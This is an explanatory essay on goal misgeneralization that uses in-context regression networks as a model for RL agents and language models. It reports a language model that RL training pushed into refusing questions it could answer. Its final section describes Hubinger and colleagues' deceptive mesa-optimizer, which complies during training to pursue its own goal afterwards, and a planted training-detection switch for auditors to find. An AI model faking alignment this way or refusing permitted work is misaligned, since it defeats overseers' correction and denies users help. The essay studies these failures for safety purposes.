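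Langosco and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly because goal failures and capability failures are hard to separate in supervised learning. An agent's understanding of how its environment works is roughly its capability, and the reward it appears to pursue is its goal. In-context regression is supervised, and the difficulty of telling a model's beliefs from its goals is a form of the same problem.

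Their formal definition requires that the agent's behaviour be more probable under a mixture of goal-directed policies than under a mixture of unoptimized ones, and that the agent's test reward be low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that they never formally define "low". In regression, the lowest possible error on the intended distribution of tasks can serve as a reference point, because the experimenter can compute it and report how far the network's error is above it.

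*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar quantity called regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return. In one of its environments, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. The paper calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount $C$. These levels correspond to distinguishing inputs in regression.

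In levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy, an agent that scores low on the true goal may just be incompetent, but one that also scores high on the proxy is competently pursuing the wrong goal. Breakdown and divergence in a regressor differ in the same way.

Suppose a share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing, and training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ and returns lie between 0 and 1, training could accept a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. If a share $\beta$ of deployment levels is distinguishing, that policy falls short on the true goal by more than $\beta C$. They also proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret falls short by at most $\varepsilon$ on any distribution of the available levels.

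Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced goal misgeneralization in two environments until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, and in a third until about 1% were. Methods that select high-regret levels for further training usually prevented misgeneralization with a smaller share of distinguishing levels. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all of these methods prevented it at 1%.

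The reasoning behind the first theorem also applies to the planted preference. By the earlier calculation, the preference adds $\alpha a^2$ to the loss if a share $\alpha$ of training queries reveals it. If $a = 3$ and training stops within 0.001 of the optimum, the preference could survive as long as fewer than about one query in 9,000 reveals it.

Regression also avoids a weakness in their experiments. The selection methods have to estimate regret. The practical estimate, based on the best return seen so far, was unreliable in the most complex environment, where one of the methods did worse than ordinary training. In regression, a formula gives the best possible prediction, so a researcher could study selection by regret without this source of error.

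These theorems cover when a proxy can survive but not which proxy an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict this from the training history. They trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, and most had a second training stage with a different target. They then had each agent choose between two objects, using 276 new pairings. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, although nothing in the training objective required this.

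Shape generally mattered more than colour, and values from the first stage persisted through the second. Brown and Young model an agent's preferences with ten hidden variables, one per feature. In the simplest version of their model, each stage changes the feature values just enough to raise its target's value to a fixed level.

With a level of 2 and the features red, black and cross, training on a red cross gives the values (1, 0, 1). A second stage on a black cross starts with a total of 1 for that object, so it adds 0.5 each to black and cross, giving (1, 0.5, 1.5). Training on the black cross alone would have given (0, 1, 1). As in the experiments, the agent still values red, and it values black less than it would have without the first stage.

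The preference for red survives, like the planted preference in the unused coordinate, because the second stage never trains against it. A builder could look for this effect in regressors by training them first on tasks that vary in one direction and then on tasks that vary in another. The maze study used one algorithm, one type of maze and one seed per agent. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the evidence that training history matters is stronger than the evidence that the order matters.

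### From small networks to language models

The most precise results about inner objectives come from linear-attention models trained only on regression. Language models use softmax attention, which already matched gradient descent less closely, and they learn in context as a by-product of predicting text. A regression prompt supplies the data for a task whose form never changes, whereas a few translation examples in a language model's prompt may only indicate which known task is wanted.

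Training on few tasks makes regression more like language modeling in this respect. A network that follows dMMSE uses the context to identify a task it has stored, so it may be a better model of how language models use examples than a network that follows ridge regression. But this similarity between the problems is not evidence that regression networks and language models solve them by the same computation.

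Shah and colleagues give an example from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with ten dialogues about evaluating arithmetic expressions. Each expression contained exactly two unknown variables, and in each dialogue the model asked for their values before answering. When given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before it answered. The ten dialogues fit both the rule of asking only for unknown values and the rule of always asking at least one question. The failure has the same form as an underdetermined regression, except that nobody can write down the objective Gopher followed.

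Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) report a more controlled case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model to answer sometimes as "Alice" and sometimes as "Bob". Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The questions are otherwise identical. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, and lowered accuracy on questions labelled B from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the questions labelled B, but training had selected Alice's policy, which refuses them.

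This is the language-model version of two formulas that agree in training but disagree elsewhere. Barzdukas and colleagues trained both policies into the model and marked every prompt with an explicit label, and they do not expect natural failures to look much like this. Their result and the Gopher example support applying a general lesson from regressors to language models, that training can settle on a rule without ever testing it against the alternatives. Their result is not evidence for the more specific idea that language models run gradient descent on the examples in their prompts. Researchers have trained language models with a built-in least-squares solver, which shows that a model can use such a solver when it has one, but ordinary models may never develop one.

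### What a regressor could and could not model

A regressor can model the situation where the training data don't determine the objective, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity. In regression, a researcher can write down both goals, calculate how much training loss separates them, and count how often each one results from different seeds and settings. This precision also makes regressors useful for testing detection methods, as in the blind test described earlier.

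Deception is out of reach. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer that behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own objective later. In their example, an agent prefers corner B of a grid, but training rewards corner A. It faces two training episodes followed by three without training. Going to B at once would lead training to change its objective, and it would reach B only once. If it goes to A twice first, it can reach B three times. They give three conditions for this kind of behaviour:

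- **An objective that extends across weight updates.** A regressor's inner objective scores one vector on one context, and nothing in it refers to later prompts or to the network's own weights.
- **A model of the selection it is under.** A trained regressor does contain information about its training, in the form of a prior on tasks. Hubinger and colleagues consider better priors on tasks a possible first step towards such a model, but a regressor's prior describes only weights and noise.
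- **An expectation that the threat of modification will end.** A regressor has no representation of training, so it cannot have an expectation about when training stops.

A builder could imitate the outward behaviour of the agent in the example by adding an input that marks training prompts and teaching the network to use one formula with the mark and another without it. An auditor could practise finding the switch. But the network would switch formulas because the builder trained it to, whereas the agent behaves well in training because doing so serves its objective. The network also has no way to seek power, because its predictions do not affect the prompts it receives next.
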